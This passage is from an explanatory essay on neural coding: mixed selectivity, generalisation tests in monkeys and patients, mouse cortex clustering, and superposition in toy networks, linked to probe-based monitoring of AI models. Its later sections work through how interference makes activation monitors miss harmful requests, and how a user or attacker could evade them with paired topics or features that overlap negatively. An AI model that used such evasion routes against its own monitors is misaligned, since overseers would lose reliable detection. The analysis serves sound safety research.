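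The loss depends on how similar the neurons are. The adding pair, q₁ = A + B and q₂ = 1 + A − B, mixes both variables in both neurons without loss, because B raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. A and B therefore change the activity in perpendicular directions, whereas with averaging the two directions are close together. Orhan and Ma also found that varying the mixing weights from neuron to neuron reduces the loss.

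Nonlinear mixing can even make a code more reliable. Johnston (2020) compared mixed and pure populations that used the same number of spikes, and the mixed ones led to many fewer decoding errors. Suppose a pure code represents each combination of A and B with one spike from a neuron for A's value and one from a neuron for B's value, while a conjunctive code uses two spikes from a single neuron for the combination. If only A changes, one spike moves to a different neuron in the pure code, but both move in the conjunctive code, so the activity patterns for the two combinations are twice as far apart. However, with ten values per variable, the conjunctive code needs 100 neurons, while the pure code needs 20.

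Reading more neurons doesn't always overcome noise. In *Neural population coding* (2015), Panzeri, Macke and colleagues explain that random variation is especially harmful when neurons vary together in the same pattern that a slightly different stimulus would produce. An observer can't distinguish this variation from a real change in the stimulus, and averaging over more neurons that share it doesn't remove it.

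### Separating situations against generalising

Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) studied another drawback of nonlinear mixing in *The sparseness of mixed selectivity neurons controls the generalization-discrimination trade-off*. Nonlinear mixing makes the activity patterns for similar inputs less alike. This helps when two similar situations require different responses, but it also makes the patterns for noisy versions of the same situation less alike, even though they should get the same response.

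They modelled neurons that receive random mixtures of two sources of information and fire only when their total input exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold makes each neuron respond to fewer inputs, which separates similar situations better but makes the responses to noisy versions of one situation less consistent. The best threshold depended on the task, but in all the realistic cases they analysed, it made each neuron respond to about one input in ten. Concept cells are somewhat more selective, having responded to about 3% of the pictures in the 2005 recordings.

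A brain can also move along this trade-off as it learns. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* contrasts two extremes. Random nonlinear mixing fills many dimensions, so it separates conditions well but generalises poorly, whereas a minimal code with few dimensions does the opposite. As monkeys in the study learned an exclusive-or rule about colours and shapes from scratch, their prefrontal activity shifted from the first code towards the second. The final code helped them apply the rule to a new set of stimuli. A readout fitted to the neurons before this learning might therefore not work well afterwards.

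### A readout that works only where it was trained

Besides tolerating noise, a readout may have to work in situations that were missing from its training. Two codes that both let a readout score perfectly in training can differ completely in how well it works in those new situations.

Let A again mean that a request is harmful and B that it concerns chemistry. Imagine four neurons, each active for a different combination of A and B. Call them n₀₀, n₁₀, n₀₁ and n₁₁, where the first digit is A and the second is B. Suppose someone trains a linear readout of A only on requests that don't concern chemistry. For these requests, n₁₀ is active if the request is harmful and n₀₀ if it is harmless, so the readout learns a positive weight for n₁₀ and a negative weight for n₀₀. The other two neurons are always silent, so their weights stay at zero.

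This readout makes no errors on new requests of the same kind. On chemistry requests, only n₀₁ or n₁₁ is active, so the weighted sum is always zero and the readout does no better than chance. Yet each of the four neurons responds to exactly one combination, and a readout trained on all four combinations would identify harmful requests without error.

With the pure pair, the readout learns to use p₁, which works equally well for chemistry. The adding pair also works for chemistry, although both its neurons are mixed. The harmless and harmful training points are (0, 1) and (1, 2), so the readout learns to add q₁ and q₂, whose sum depends only on A.

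Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, call this test cross-condition generalisation. They train a linear decoder on some conditions, test it on others, and average over all the ways of choosing the training and test conditions. If the decoder does significantly better than it would if the conditions were at random positions in activity space, they say the population represents the variable in an abstract format. They contrast this with shattering dimensionality, the average performance of linear readouts over all the ways of dividing the conditions into two equal groups. Four conditions allow three such divisions: by A, by B and by "exactly one".

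High scores on one measure usually come with low scores on the other, but Bernardi and colleagues show that a code can score well on both. One way is to bend a square moderately, as the conjunction neuron c does to the pure pair. The next table shows how often a readout of A is right when its weights are the difference between its two training points and its threshold is halfway between them. A sum exactly at the threshold counts as a guess.

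| Code | Trained without chemistry, tested on chemistry | Trained on chemistry, tested without it | Can a linear readout compute "exactly one"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per combination | 50% | 50% | yes |
| Pure pair | 100% | 100% | no |
| Adding pair | 100% | 100% | no |
| Pure pair with c | 100% | 75% | yes |
| Pure pair with c at half strength | 100% | 100% | yes |

Among chemistry requests, c at full strength is as good a sign of harm as p₁, so a readout trained on those requests relies on both. Outside chemistry, c doesn't fire, and a harmful request only just reaches the threshold. When c is at half strength, the readout relies mostly on p₁ and still works outside chemistry. A half-strength c is also enough to compute "exactly one", but the readout then has to give it twice as much weight, which doubles the effect of any noise in c.

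### Hidden rules in monkeys and patients

Bernardi and colleagues applied both measures to monkeys that had to keep track of a hidden rule. A monkey held down a button and saw one of four familiar images. It had to release the button for two of the images and keep holding it for the other two. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward, and correct responses to the others only avoided a time-out. After 50 to 70 trials, the responses and rewards changed for all four images at once, without any signal. The four images and two sets of rules, or contexts, made eight conditions.

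The monkeys' behaviour shows that they had learned the structure of the task. On the first image after a switch, they did worse than chance because they followed the old rule. After that, they did better than chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rule. They could not have done this by relearning each image separately, so they must have inferred that the context had changed.

The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex, another frontal area. Neurons that responded to only one variable were rare. Eight conditions can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, only three of which correspond to the context, the reward and the correct action. The researchers tested all 35 to avoid assuming in advance which variables the brain represented.

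In all three areas, the population represented several variables in an abstract format, including the context, which no single image revealed. For example, a decoder trained to identify the context on rewarded trials could also identify it on unrewarded ones. Linear readouts could decode many of the other divisions, so the populations had both the abstraction and the high dimensionality of the bent square. The geometry varied with the events of the task and with how well the monkeys performed, so a readout that works at one moment may fail at another.

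In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024), Courellis, Minxha and colleagues gave a similar task to 17 epilepsy patients. On each trial, a patient saw one of four pictures, pressed one of two buttons and received a high or low reward. From time to time, the correct buttons for all four pictures reversed together without warning. A patient who understood this could notice the reversal on one picture and respond correctly to the others straight away. Patients made this inference in 22 sessions. In another 14, they performed the task well but had to relearn the pictures one by one.

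The researchers analysed 2,694 neurons, 494 of them in the hippocampus and the rest in the amygdala and several areas of the cortex. Many responded to mixtures of the task's variables. Only the hippocampus represented several variables, including the hidden context, in an abstract format at once, and only in the sessions with successful inference.

The patients who made the inference might have differed from the others in some other way, such as alertness. But the hippocampal geometry was similar whether patients learned the structure through trial and error or from a spoken explanation. This makes it more likely that the geometry correlates with understanding the task, although it doesn't show that the geometry causes the inference. The task also had only eight conditions, so even a successful test of generalisation covers a very limited range of new situations. The researchers say in *The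 shape of our thoughts*, a post about the work, that they want to use richer and more natural tasks.

Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze*, used a more natural task, in which people moved a joystick to chase prey through a virtual space while avoiding predators. Hippocampal neurons responded to mixtures of the player's, prey's and predator's positions and the player's gaze. The geometry of the population's activity still allowed generalisation across position and gaze.

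These hippocampal neurons respond much less cleanly than the concept cells in the same region, whose firing did not depend on which story a person appeared in. One possible reason is that the stories did not change what the patients had to do, whereas the hidden context determined the right answer.

Measuring how mixed the individual neurons are would not have predicted any of these generalisation results. In the imaginary code with one neuron per combination, every neuron is nonlinearly mixed with respect to A and B, and readouts fail in new conditions. Populations in monkeys and patients also contained mixed neurons, but their readouts succeeded. An observer therefore has to test the readout itself in conditions that were missing from its training. Likewise, a probe that learned to detect deception from one kind of lie has to be tested on other kinds.

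## Forty-three regions of mouse cortex: how common specialised neurons are

Neuroscientists have reached opposite conclusions about how specialised neurons are, but it is hard to tell why because they have usually studied different animals, regions and tasks. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (2024; final version in *Nature*, 2026), Posani, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by applying one analysis to 43 regions of the mouse cortex during a single task. They concluded that specialised neurons exist but are exceptions, according to *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, an article from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute.

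The data came from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose paper *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* describes recordings of 621,733 neurons in 139 mice. Twelve laboratories trained mice on the same task. A mouse sees an image on the left or right of a screen and turns a wheel to bring it to the centre, which earns a drop of water. The image varies from clear to invisible. In some blocks of trials it appears on the left 80% of the time, and in others 80% on the right, so a mouse that can't see the image does best by guessing the more likely side. The 2024 preprint covers 13,733 cortical neurons, and a revised version from Posani and colleagues covers more than 14,000.

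### A profile for each neuron

The researchers described each neuron by its response to eight variables: the block, the image's side and contrast, the mouse's choice, the outcome, and the movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. A regression predicted the neuron's activity as a weighted sum of these variables, with weights that could change during the trial. Fitting a separate weight for every moment would have required too many parameters, so all neurons shared a small set of time courses. The researchers then summed each variable's weights over the trial, and the eight sums formed the neuron's profile.

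The regression explained 16% of the variance in activity on average. Much of the rest is probably noise, but some may reflect variables the researchers left out, such as paw movements and pupil size, for which many sessions lacked data. They excluded neurons if the regression predicted their activity little better than the average response to each condition did.

### Testing whether the profiles form groups

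If neurons had distinct jobs, their profiles should form separate groups, a pattern neuroscientists call a categorical code. The researchers used the standard k-means algorithm to sort each region's neurons into groups with similar profiles. They calculated a silhouette score, which compares each neuron's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. In the usual version of the score, a neuron at an average distance of 1 from its own group and 4 from the nearest other group scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A neuron halfway between two groups scores 0.

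K-means divides any cloud of points into groups, even if the cloud has no distinct clusters, and a long, thin cloud can score fairly high. Posani and colleagues therefore generated artificial neurons from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same average, spread and correlations as the real profiles. They repeatedly sorted these the same way and checked whether the real neurons scored higher. The real neurons did score higher in the primary visual cortex, although some of the groups k-means found there also appeared in the artificial data.

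The researchers tested only the regions with at least 50 usable neurons, about 20 of the 43. Only three passed the test after correction for multiple comparisons: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and the part of the primary touch cortex that serves the forelimb. Grouping weakened from sensory regions towards cognitive ones (a rank correlation of −0.63 with a region's position in the hierarchy).

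Groups reappeared when the researchers pooled neurons from several regions that had no groups of their own. The pooled touch and movement regions scored about seven standard deviations above the artificial data. Prefrontal regions still showed no groups when pooled, but the cortex as a whole did. Columbia's Zuckerman Institute reports that a neuron's responses also reveal, with surprising accuracy, which of the cortex's large modules it belongs to. Posani compares this to a map of voters, where areas lean different ways but each contains a mixture of opinions. *Neurons throughout the brain embed robust signatures of their anatomical location* gives separate evidence that a neuron's pulses carry information about its location.

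A categorical code need not be localist, though. One group in the visual cortex responded to a combination of the image's side, its contrast and the mouse's choice. Inácio, Lam and colleagues (2025) also note, in *Brain-wide presynaptic networks of functionally distinct cortical neurons*, that neurons in primary sensory cortex differ in their selectivity and respond to several aspects of behaviour as well as to stimuli. A region could also fail the test and still contain some localist neurons. If 2% of its neurons each responded to a single variable, they would hardly change the average silhouette score. The test is good evidence against a general division of labour within most regions, but it doesn't rule out a few specialised neurons.

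### Computing shattering dimensionality

Posani and colleagues also tested what a linear readout could extract from each region as a whole. They measured shattering dimensionality as the share of balanced divisions on which a readout performed well enough, whereas Bernardi and colleagues had averaged performance across divisions.

The four combinations of A and B allow three such divisions. Suppose a region has only one neuron, with activity 2A + B, which is 0, 2, 1 and 3 down the rows of the earlier table. A threshold of 1.5 separates the conditions by A, but no threshold can separate them by B or by "exactly one". The shattering dimensionality is therefore 1/3.

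The next table compares this neuron with the pure pair, with and without the conjunction neuron c, and adds the participation ratio, another common measure of dimensionality. This ratio is 1 if the conditions vary along a single direction in activity space and n if they vary equally along n perpendicular directions. It equals (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …), where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along these directions.

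| Code | Shattering dimensionality | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron, 2A + B | 1/3 | 1 |
| Pure pair | 2/3 | 2 |
| Pure pair with c | 1 | 2.1 |
| Pure pair with c, and p₁ ten times as strong | 1 | 1.03 |

In the last row, p₁ accounts for nearly all the variance, so the participation ratio is almost as low as for a single neuron. But a readout can give p₁ a tenth of the weight and still make every division, as long as noise doesn't hide the signals from the two weaker neurons.

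For the real data, the researchers used four variables with two values each (side, contrast, block and whisker movement), which gave 16 conditions. They first merged any conditions that a readout couldn't tell apart. The number left ranged from five in the part of the touch cortex that serves the nose to 16 in the secondary motor cortex. Sixteen conditions have 6,435 balanced divisions, so the researchers tested a random sample of 200. The shattering dimensionality was about 0.9 or higher in almost all the regions they analysed, including the sensory ones.

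This is less impressive than it sounds, because merging conditions makes a high score easier to reach. If a region carried only A, the four conditions in the example would merge into two. The one remaining division would be readable, so the region would score a perfect 1 with no information about B. The researchers acknowledge this in the abstract of a CNRS talk, *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy* (2026), which describes separability as maximal relative to the information each region encodes. The result is still informative, since the neuron with activity 2A + B distinguishes all four conditions but scores only 1/3.

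The threshold for success was also low. A division counted as readable if the readout was right 65% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. That threshold is reasonable for showing that a small sample of noisy neurons carries some information, but an alarm with 65% accuracy and equal error rates on harmful and harmless cases would go off for 35% of the harmless ones.

### High-dimensional by one measure and low by another

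The visual cortex has a lower-dimensional code than the prefrontal cortex by one measure but not by another. The participation ratio rose from sensory to cognitive regions (rank correlation 0.75), while shattering dimensionality hardly changed. The paper's title described the code as "always high-dimensional" in the preprint and "highly separable" in the *Nature* version.

Posani and colleagues explain the rise in the participation ratio partly by the weaker grouping of neurons. If every neuron in a group had exactly the same profile, the group would act as one large neuron, and k groups could fill at most k dimensions. For k groups at random positions, M distinguishable conditions and a spread of σ within each group, they derived an upper limit on the participation ratio:

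M·K / (1 + M + K), where K = k(1 + σ²)²

With 16 conditions and five groups of identical neurons, the limit is 3.6, but it increases to 8.6 if σ rises to 1. So even a region with recognisable groups can have a high-dimensional code if the neurons within each group differ enough. Across regions, the formula predicted the measured ratios fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72.

Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, warns that neuroscientists use "dimensionality" for several quantities. The ambient dimensionality is the number of recorded neurons. The embedding dimensionality is the number of directions the activity fills, which both of Posani's measures are meant to estimate. The intrinsic dimensionality is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on the surface where the activity lies. Perich compares this surface to an origami crane, which fills three dimensions although its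 paper has only two.

All three numbers differ for the grid cells of rats, which fire at regularly spaced locations as the animal moves. Researchers recorded more than a hundred of these cells. Their activity filled about six dimensions but lay on a two-dimensional surface shaped like a doughnut. The two coordinates on that surface were enough to decode the animal's movements accurately, but a linear readout works in the six-dimensional space and can't flatten the surface into two dimensions.

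Even a code with thousands of dimensions can have a low participation ratio. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that the variance in people's responses to natural scenes declines as a power law across nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions, and calls the code fundamentally high-dimensional. If the variance along the nth direction were proportional to 1/n, 10,000 directions would give a participation ratio of only 58. Keeping only the strongest directions would discard whatever the brain encodes in the others.

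### Specialised neurons in the frontal cortex

The best evidence for specialised neurons outside the sensory regions comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region involved in judging the value of options. In *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (2019), Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues recorded neurons there while rats smelled a mixture of two odours and went left or right for water, depending on which odour was stronger. One side offered a larger reward, which switched sides every 80 trials. A rat that was unsure which odour was stronger did best by choosing the side with the larger reward.

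Hirokawa and colleagues found nine groups of neurons, which encoded the information needed for the decision. They found that neurons sending their output to the striatum, a deeper region that helps select actions, carried a single variable, the integrated value of the choice. Hocker, Brody and colleagues (*Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards*, 2021) also found groups of neurons in rats doing a different task. Just before the rat chose, only one group encoded past rewards, and its responses resembled those of the neurons projecting to the striatum. Onken, Xie and colleagues (*Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, 2019) used a different clustering method and found a categorical code for economic choices.

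A difference in statistics probably doesn't explain the disagreement, at least with Hirokawa, because Posani and colleagues modelled their artificial neurons on the test that Hirokawa's team had used. A difference in region is more plausible. The preprint's clustering results include only one orbitofrontal region, so the mouse study barely covers the area where others have found specialists. The wheel task also doesn't involve comparing larger and smaller rewards, which was central to the rats' task.

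Liam Paninski, a senior author of the mouse study, gives another explanation in The Transmitter's article *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*. He says studies reporting specialised neurons typically lower a single electrode into the brain, which can miss quieter neighbours that respond to many things. This could explain why such studies overestimate how common specialists are. It doesn't apply to a group that researchers identified by where its neurons send their output, because they didn't choose those neurons for having clear responses. The article also quotes the neuroscientist Benjamin Hayden, whose team found that a diverse population of neurons handles value in a risky-choice task, whereas the standard account predicts a cluster of value neurons.

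Some analyses assume that neurons are specialised. Livi and colleagues had described how different layers of the mouse orbitofrontal cortex represent different decision variables, but their method allowed each neuron only one variable. Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped this constraint in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* and found that the organisation did not depend on it. The differences between layers are therefore not evidence that individual neurons are specialised.

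Posani and colleagues name the task as the main limitation of their mouse study. It was fairly simple, and the mice had practised it extensively and learned no other. The researchers cite work on artificial networks in which complex tasks required groups of specialised neurons but simple ones did not, so a mouse that switched between several demanding tasks might show more grouping. Fusi also told The Transmitter that neurons might respond differently in emotional, real-world situations.

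More tasks could reveal new groups, but a neuron that already responds to whisker movement, the block and the outcome would still be mixed. The finding that many neurons are mixed is therefore more secure than the finding that they don't form groups. Correlations between variables are a bigger threat to the finding of mixing. A trained mouse usually turns the wheel in the direction the image requires, so it may be hard to distinguish by regression a neuron that responds to the image's side from one that responds to the choice or the movement.

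### Region, task and method of recording

The table sets these results beside the earlier recordings from humans and monkeys.

| Region | Task | Code that researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Human medial temporal lobe | Looking at familiar people and things | Sparse, with cells for one or a few concepts |
| Human hippocampus | Inferring a hidden rule | Mixed, with the rule readable from the population |
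| Monkey prefrontal cortex | Remembering two objects in order | Mixed, partly nonlinear |
| Rat orbitofrontal cortex | Weighing an odour against a reward | Groups, one of which carries a single variable |
| Mouse primary sensory cortex | Turning a wheel towards the centre | Groups in three regions, some of them mixed |
| Most other mouse regions tested | Turning a wheel towards the centre | Diverse mixtures without clear groups |

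Brain region affects the code but doesn't determine it alone, since the human hippocampus appears in both of the first two rows. Researchers find concept cells when they show people many familiar things and follow up on the pictures that make a neuron fire. They find mixed neurons when they have an animal or person combine a few variables and analyse every neuron they record. A mouse turning a wheel never sees dozens of different individuals, so the experiment could not have revealed concept cells even if the cortex contained them.

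Mixed codes may also need less explanation than specialised neurons. Anne Churchland, who helped collect the mouse data, told The Transmitter that a brain is easier to build if its connections don't have to reach precise targets. Posani and colleagues add that artificial networks with random connections often have high-dimensional activity before any training. Specialised neurons may then appear mainly where something favours them, such as a downstream region that needs one variable in particular.

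The share of neurons counted as mixed can depend as much on the definition used as on the brain region recorded. In *Multidimensional Neural Selectivity in the Primate Amygdala*, 11 of 308 neurons (3.6%) responded to a combination of an image's category and value without also responding to either alone. Including those that responded to the combination and also to category or value alone raises the figure to 62 (20%). In the amygdala's basal nucleus, half of the neurons responded to more than one feature of the stimulus.

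When the measurement is taken matters too. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, recorded neurons in a visual region of the monkey brain that respond selectively to faces. The neurons' activity was at first suited to detecting a face, but within the same response the whole population switched to a code that distinguished one face from another.

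## Small networks that store more features than they have dimensions

Nobody has a complete list of the variables that a mouse's neurons encode, so a neuron that looks mixed may encode a single variable that no one has thought of. Small artificial networks avoid this problem because researchers can decide in advance which features the network has to represent. They can vary how often the features occur or how many neurons the network has, and see what kind of code results from training.

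The best-known experiments of this kind come from Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to squeeze a list of features through a layer with fewer dimensions than features. Each feature fᵢ is 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network gives each feature a direction wᵢ in the narrow layer, multiplies it by the feature's value and adds up the results:

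h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

To estimate feature i from h, the network takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of h, using the coordinates of wᵢ as weights. It then adds a constant and applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the directions and constants to reduce the squared errors, and errors on important features count for more.

Real networks are far more complicated, but their activity seems to add up in roughly this way. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave an image-recognition network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The sum of the network's activity for the two separate pictures was close to its activity for the combined picture.

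### When a feature gets its own dimension

Training can give a feature its own dimension (a direction perpendicular to all the others), make it share dimensions with other features, or drop it by shrinking its direction to zero. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five dimensions to store 20 features of decreasing importance. When every feature was always active, the five most important features each got their own dimension and the other 15 were dropped. As the researchers made the features active less often, the less important ones began to share dimensions, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. When all the features were very rarely active, even the most important ones shared dimensions.

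A formula for networks without the final ReLU shows what training has to balance. The loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The sum on the left shrinks as the network stores more features at full length. The sum on the right is the interference, which grows as their directions overlap, and without a ReLU it always outweighs the benefit of storing an extra feature. With a ReLU, two features in opposite directions interfere only when both are active. If just one is active, it pushes the estimate of the other below zero, and the ReLU removes the error.

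The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the other. The network can store them as h = f₁ − f₂, estimate f₁ as h when h is positive, and estimate f₂ as −h when h is negative. It makes a mistake only when both features are active, because h is then 0 and it estimates both as 0. If an error on f₁ adds 1 to the loss and an error on f₂ adds I, where I is at most 1, sharing the dimension gives an average loss of (1 + I)p². Storing only f₁ and always estimating f₂ as 0 gives an average loss of I·p. Sharing therefore gives a lower loss when p is below I/(1 + I). This threshold is 50% if the features are equally important, and about 9% if f₂ is a tenth as important as f₁.

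Width matters mainly in proportion to the number of features. When there were many equally important features, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network stored. Elhage and colleagues also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. Three features spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane score 2/3 each, and five arranged in a pentagon score 2/5 each.

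Networks are more likely to share dimensions among features when all the features are rare, but they may drop a feature that is much rarer than the others. The researchers took a network that stored five features as a pentagon and made one of them rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times as rare as the others, the best solution dropped it and stored the other four as two pairs of opposite directions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) also reports that toy networks represent frequent features better, and that they store most features either at nearly full length or hardly at all. This matters for monitoring because no readout can find a feature that the layer doesn't store, and a dangerous kind of reasoning that was rare in training might have no direction of its own.

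### Reading two features from one dimension

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to read f₁ from the code h = f₁ − f₂. Both features contribute equally to the variance of h, so the best linear estimate explains exactly half of the variance of f₁, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, which approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

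| How often each feature is active | Variance explained by the best linear estimate | Variance explained by the ReLU readout |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 57% |
| 10% | 50% | 89% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |

For an alarm, the linear estimate works as well as the ReLU here, even though it explains only half the variance. The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2. At p = 1%, this is 0.51 if only f₁ is active, −0.49 if only f₂ is active, and 0.01 if both or neither are. An alarm with a threshold of 0.5 never goes off by mistake and misses f₁ only when f₂ is active too. The ReLU readout with the same threshold raises the same alarms. The linear estimate explains less variance because its values are wrong (0.51 instead of 1), but the alarm depends only on whether they exceed 0.5.

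The missed cases are a bigger problem. If the features are independent and p is 1%, recall is 99%. But if f₁ means that a request is harmful and f₂ that it concerns gardening, the monitor misses every harmful request about gardening, and a user who knew this could evade it by mentioning gardening. A different readout of h wouldn't help, because h is 0 whether both features are active or neither is.

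Elhage and colleagues found that features that never occur together in training tend to be stored in opposite directions, where sharing a dimension causes the least interference. If large models do the same, a monitor could be most likely to miss combinations that were rare in training, such as instructions for a weapon inside a bedtime story.

### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and mixed selectivity

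The single neuron in this example is polysemantic, because it responds to two unrelated features. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety, describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers who tested similar neurons found that other sleek things did not activate them, which is evidence against the idea that they represent something cats and cars share, such as sleekness.

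A network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. Both neurons in the adding pair respond to harm and to chemistry, but the pair is a rotated and enlarged version of the pure pair. A rotation changes what each neuron responds to but not the angles between feature directions, so the two features still don't interfere. Shi and colleagues therefore say a network uses superposition when its feature directions overlap and some readout can still recover the features. They also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights left some neurons polysemantic even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

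Nonlinear mixed selectivity doesn't prove superposition either. If we add the conjunction neuron c to the two pure neurons and count "both" as a third feature, the three neurons represent three features along perpendicular axes.

| Code | Polysemantic neurons? | Overlapping directions? | Nonlinear mixing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure pair | no | no | no |
| Adding pair | yes | no | no |
| Pure pair with c | no | no | yes |
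| One neuron, f₁ − f₂ | yes | yes | no |

An observer who reads the whole layer can undo a rotation, but superposition still causes interference for that observer.

Superposition also makes networks look more different than they are. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) calculated that if two networks store the same n features along unrelated random directions in m dimensions, with m much smaller than n, two standard measures of similarity fall to about m/n. Even if two models store the same concept of deception, a developer can't expect a probe trained on one to work on the other.

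### Interference in 4,096 dimensions

Large networks have much more room for overlapping directions. Only m directions can be exactly perpendicular in m dimensions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with m.

If a layer has 4,096 dimensions and every feature has a random direction of length 1, the overlap wᵢ·wⱼ between two directions wᵢ and wⱼ is typically about 0.016 in size and is equally likely to be positive or negative. Rotating the space so that wᵢ lies along the first axis doesn't change the overlap, which then equals the first coordinate of wⱼ. The squares of wⱼ's 4,096 coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/4,096, and the square root of that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

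Suppose a monitor reads feature i by using wᵢ as its weights. The result is fᵢ plus interference from the other active features. If k other features are active and each has the value 1, the interference is a sum of k random overlaps, so its standard deviation is √(k/4,096). The table shows how often the interference causes errors if the monitored feature is either 0 or 1 and the alarm threshold is 0.5.

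| Other active features | Standard deviation of the interference | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% | 99.9% |
| 300 | 0.27 | 3.2% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 16% | 84% |

This calculation depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many the layer stores. The number stored does affect how much variance a linear estimate can explain. If 40,960 independent features with equal variance share the 4,096 dimensions, a bound in the survey by Shi and colleagues implies that the best linear estimates explain only 10% of a feature's variance on average. Yet with 100 other features active, the alarm still catches 99.9% of cases.

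Even the 0.07% false positive rate may be too high in practice. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful and the monitor reads each conversation once, it raises about 690 false alarms and 100 real ones. If it reads every token, 1,000 independent readings would produce at least one false alarm in half of harmless conversations, though readings of neighbouring tokens are far from independent. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduces the false positive rate to about four in a million and still gives 97% recall. With 1,000 other features active, the same threshold gives an 8% false positive rate and only 73% recall.

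*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how many features are active in a real model. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, from dictionaries of up to 34 million. The true number could be higher, because the dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in the model's activations unexplained.

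The calculation conveniently assumes that all active features have the same strength, that the interference follows a bell curve, and that the feature's exact direction is known. It is pessimistic in one respect, because a trained probe doesn't have to use wᵢ as its weights and can learn weights that reduce interference from the features that interfere most often.

Treating the overlaps as random is more dangerous. If 33 active features each have an overlap of +1/64 with the monitored one, their combined interference is 0.52, which sets off the alarm. A harmless topic that activates such a group would cause false alarms in nearly every conversation about it. An attacker could instead look for features with negative overlaps and use them to hide a harmful request. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to small, deliberate changes to the input more than tripled as superposition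 formed. But features that often occurred together tended to end up with perpendicular directions after training, which would make groups whose interference adds up less common than chance suggests.

### How many dimensions each readout needs

A linear readout that has to work for every combination of k active features needs about k²/ε² dimensions to keep its error below ε. When features far outnumber the m dimensions, even the best arrangement leaves some pairs overlapping by about 1/√m, and in the worst case k such overlaps add up to k/√m. So 4,096 dimensions can guarantee an error of at most 0.5 for only about 32 active features.

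Shi and colleagues compare this with the width that other readouts need to recover k active features out of d.

| Readout | Width needed |
|---|---|
| One weighted sum per feature | About k², times a factor that grows with log d |
| Weighted sums followed by a ReLU | No general rule, since it depends on the features' values and on which occur together |
| Sparse optimisation | About k·log(d/k), if the directions are suitable, as random ones usually are |
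| Any readout at all | Depends on whether different combinations produce different h |

Sparse optimisation searches for a small set of features whose directions add up to h. With 100 active features (k) out of a million (d), and ignoring constant factors, k·log(d/k) is about 920, while k² is 10,000 before including the logarithmic factor. The survey credits Garg and colleagues with a proof that no linear readout can do much better than k², but the proof covers k only up to roughly the logarithm of d, so it doesn't strictly apply to this example.

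No readout can distinguish combinations of features that produce the same h. For example, three directions at 120 degrees in a plane add up to zero, so if all three features are equally active, h is zero, just as when none are active.

These widths are for guarantees that cover every combination of features, including ones that never occur. With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, a linear readout falls well short of such a guarantee, but it makes few errors on typical combinations, which may be good enough for catching ordinary misuse. A monitor that someone is trying to evade needs something closer to the guarantee, because that person can search for combinations the readout gets wrong. Sparse optimisation would help, but it requires the directions of all the features, which developers of real models can only estimate, for instance with learned dictionaries.

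A readout can also detect a combination that the network never uses. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues in which each neuron receives input from a random subset of yes-or-no features and fires when at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both features A and B gives a readout for "A and B", and the same method works for every other pair. Suitable random networks allow this without any training. A probe for "the model believes this is false and is saying it is true" could therefore succeed on a model that never combines those two facts.

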